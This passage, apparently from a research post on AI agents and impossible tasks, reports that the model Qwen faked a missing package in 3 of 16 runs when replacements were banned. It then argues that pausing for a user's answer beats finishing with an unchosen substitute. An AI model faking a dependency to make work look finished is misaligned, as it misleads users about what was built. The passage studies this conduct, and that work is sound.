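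When Matter's prompt banned replacements but offered no reporting tool, Qwen faked the package in only 3 of 16 runs. In the other 13, it kept working on the impossible task until it reached the 60-step limit.

Delay is a bigger problem when nobody is there to answer. An agent that runs into N at midnight might wait eight hours for a reply. Meanwhile, it can finish whatever doesn't depend on the package, so the user loses only the time needed for the remaining work. If everything depends on N, the user will wake up to an unfinished task and a question, which is still better than a finished task that uses a package nobody chose.
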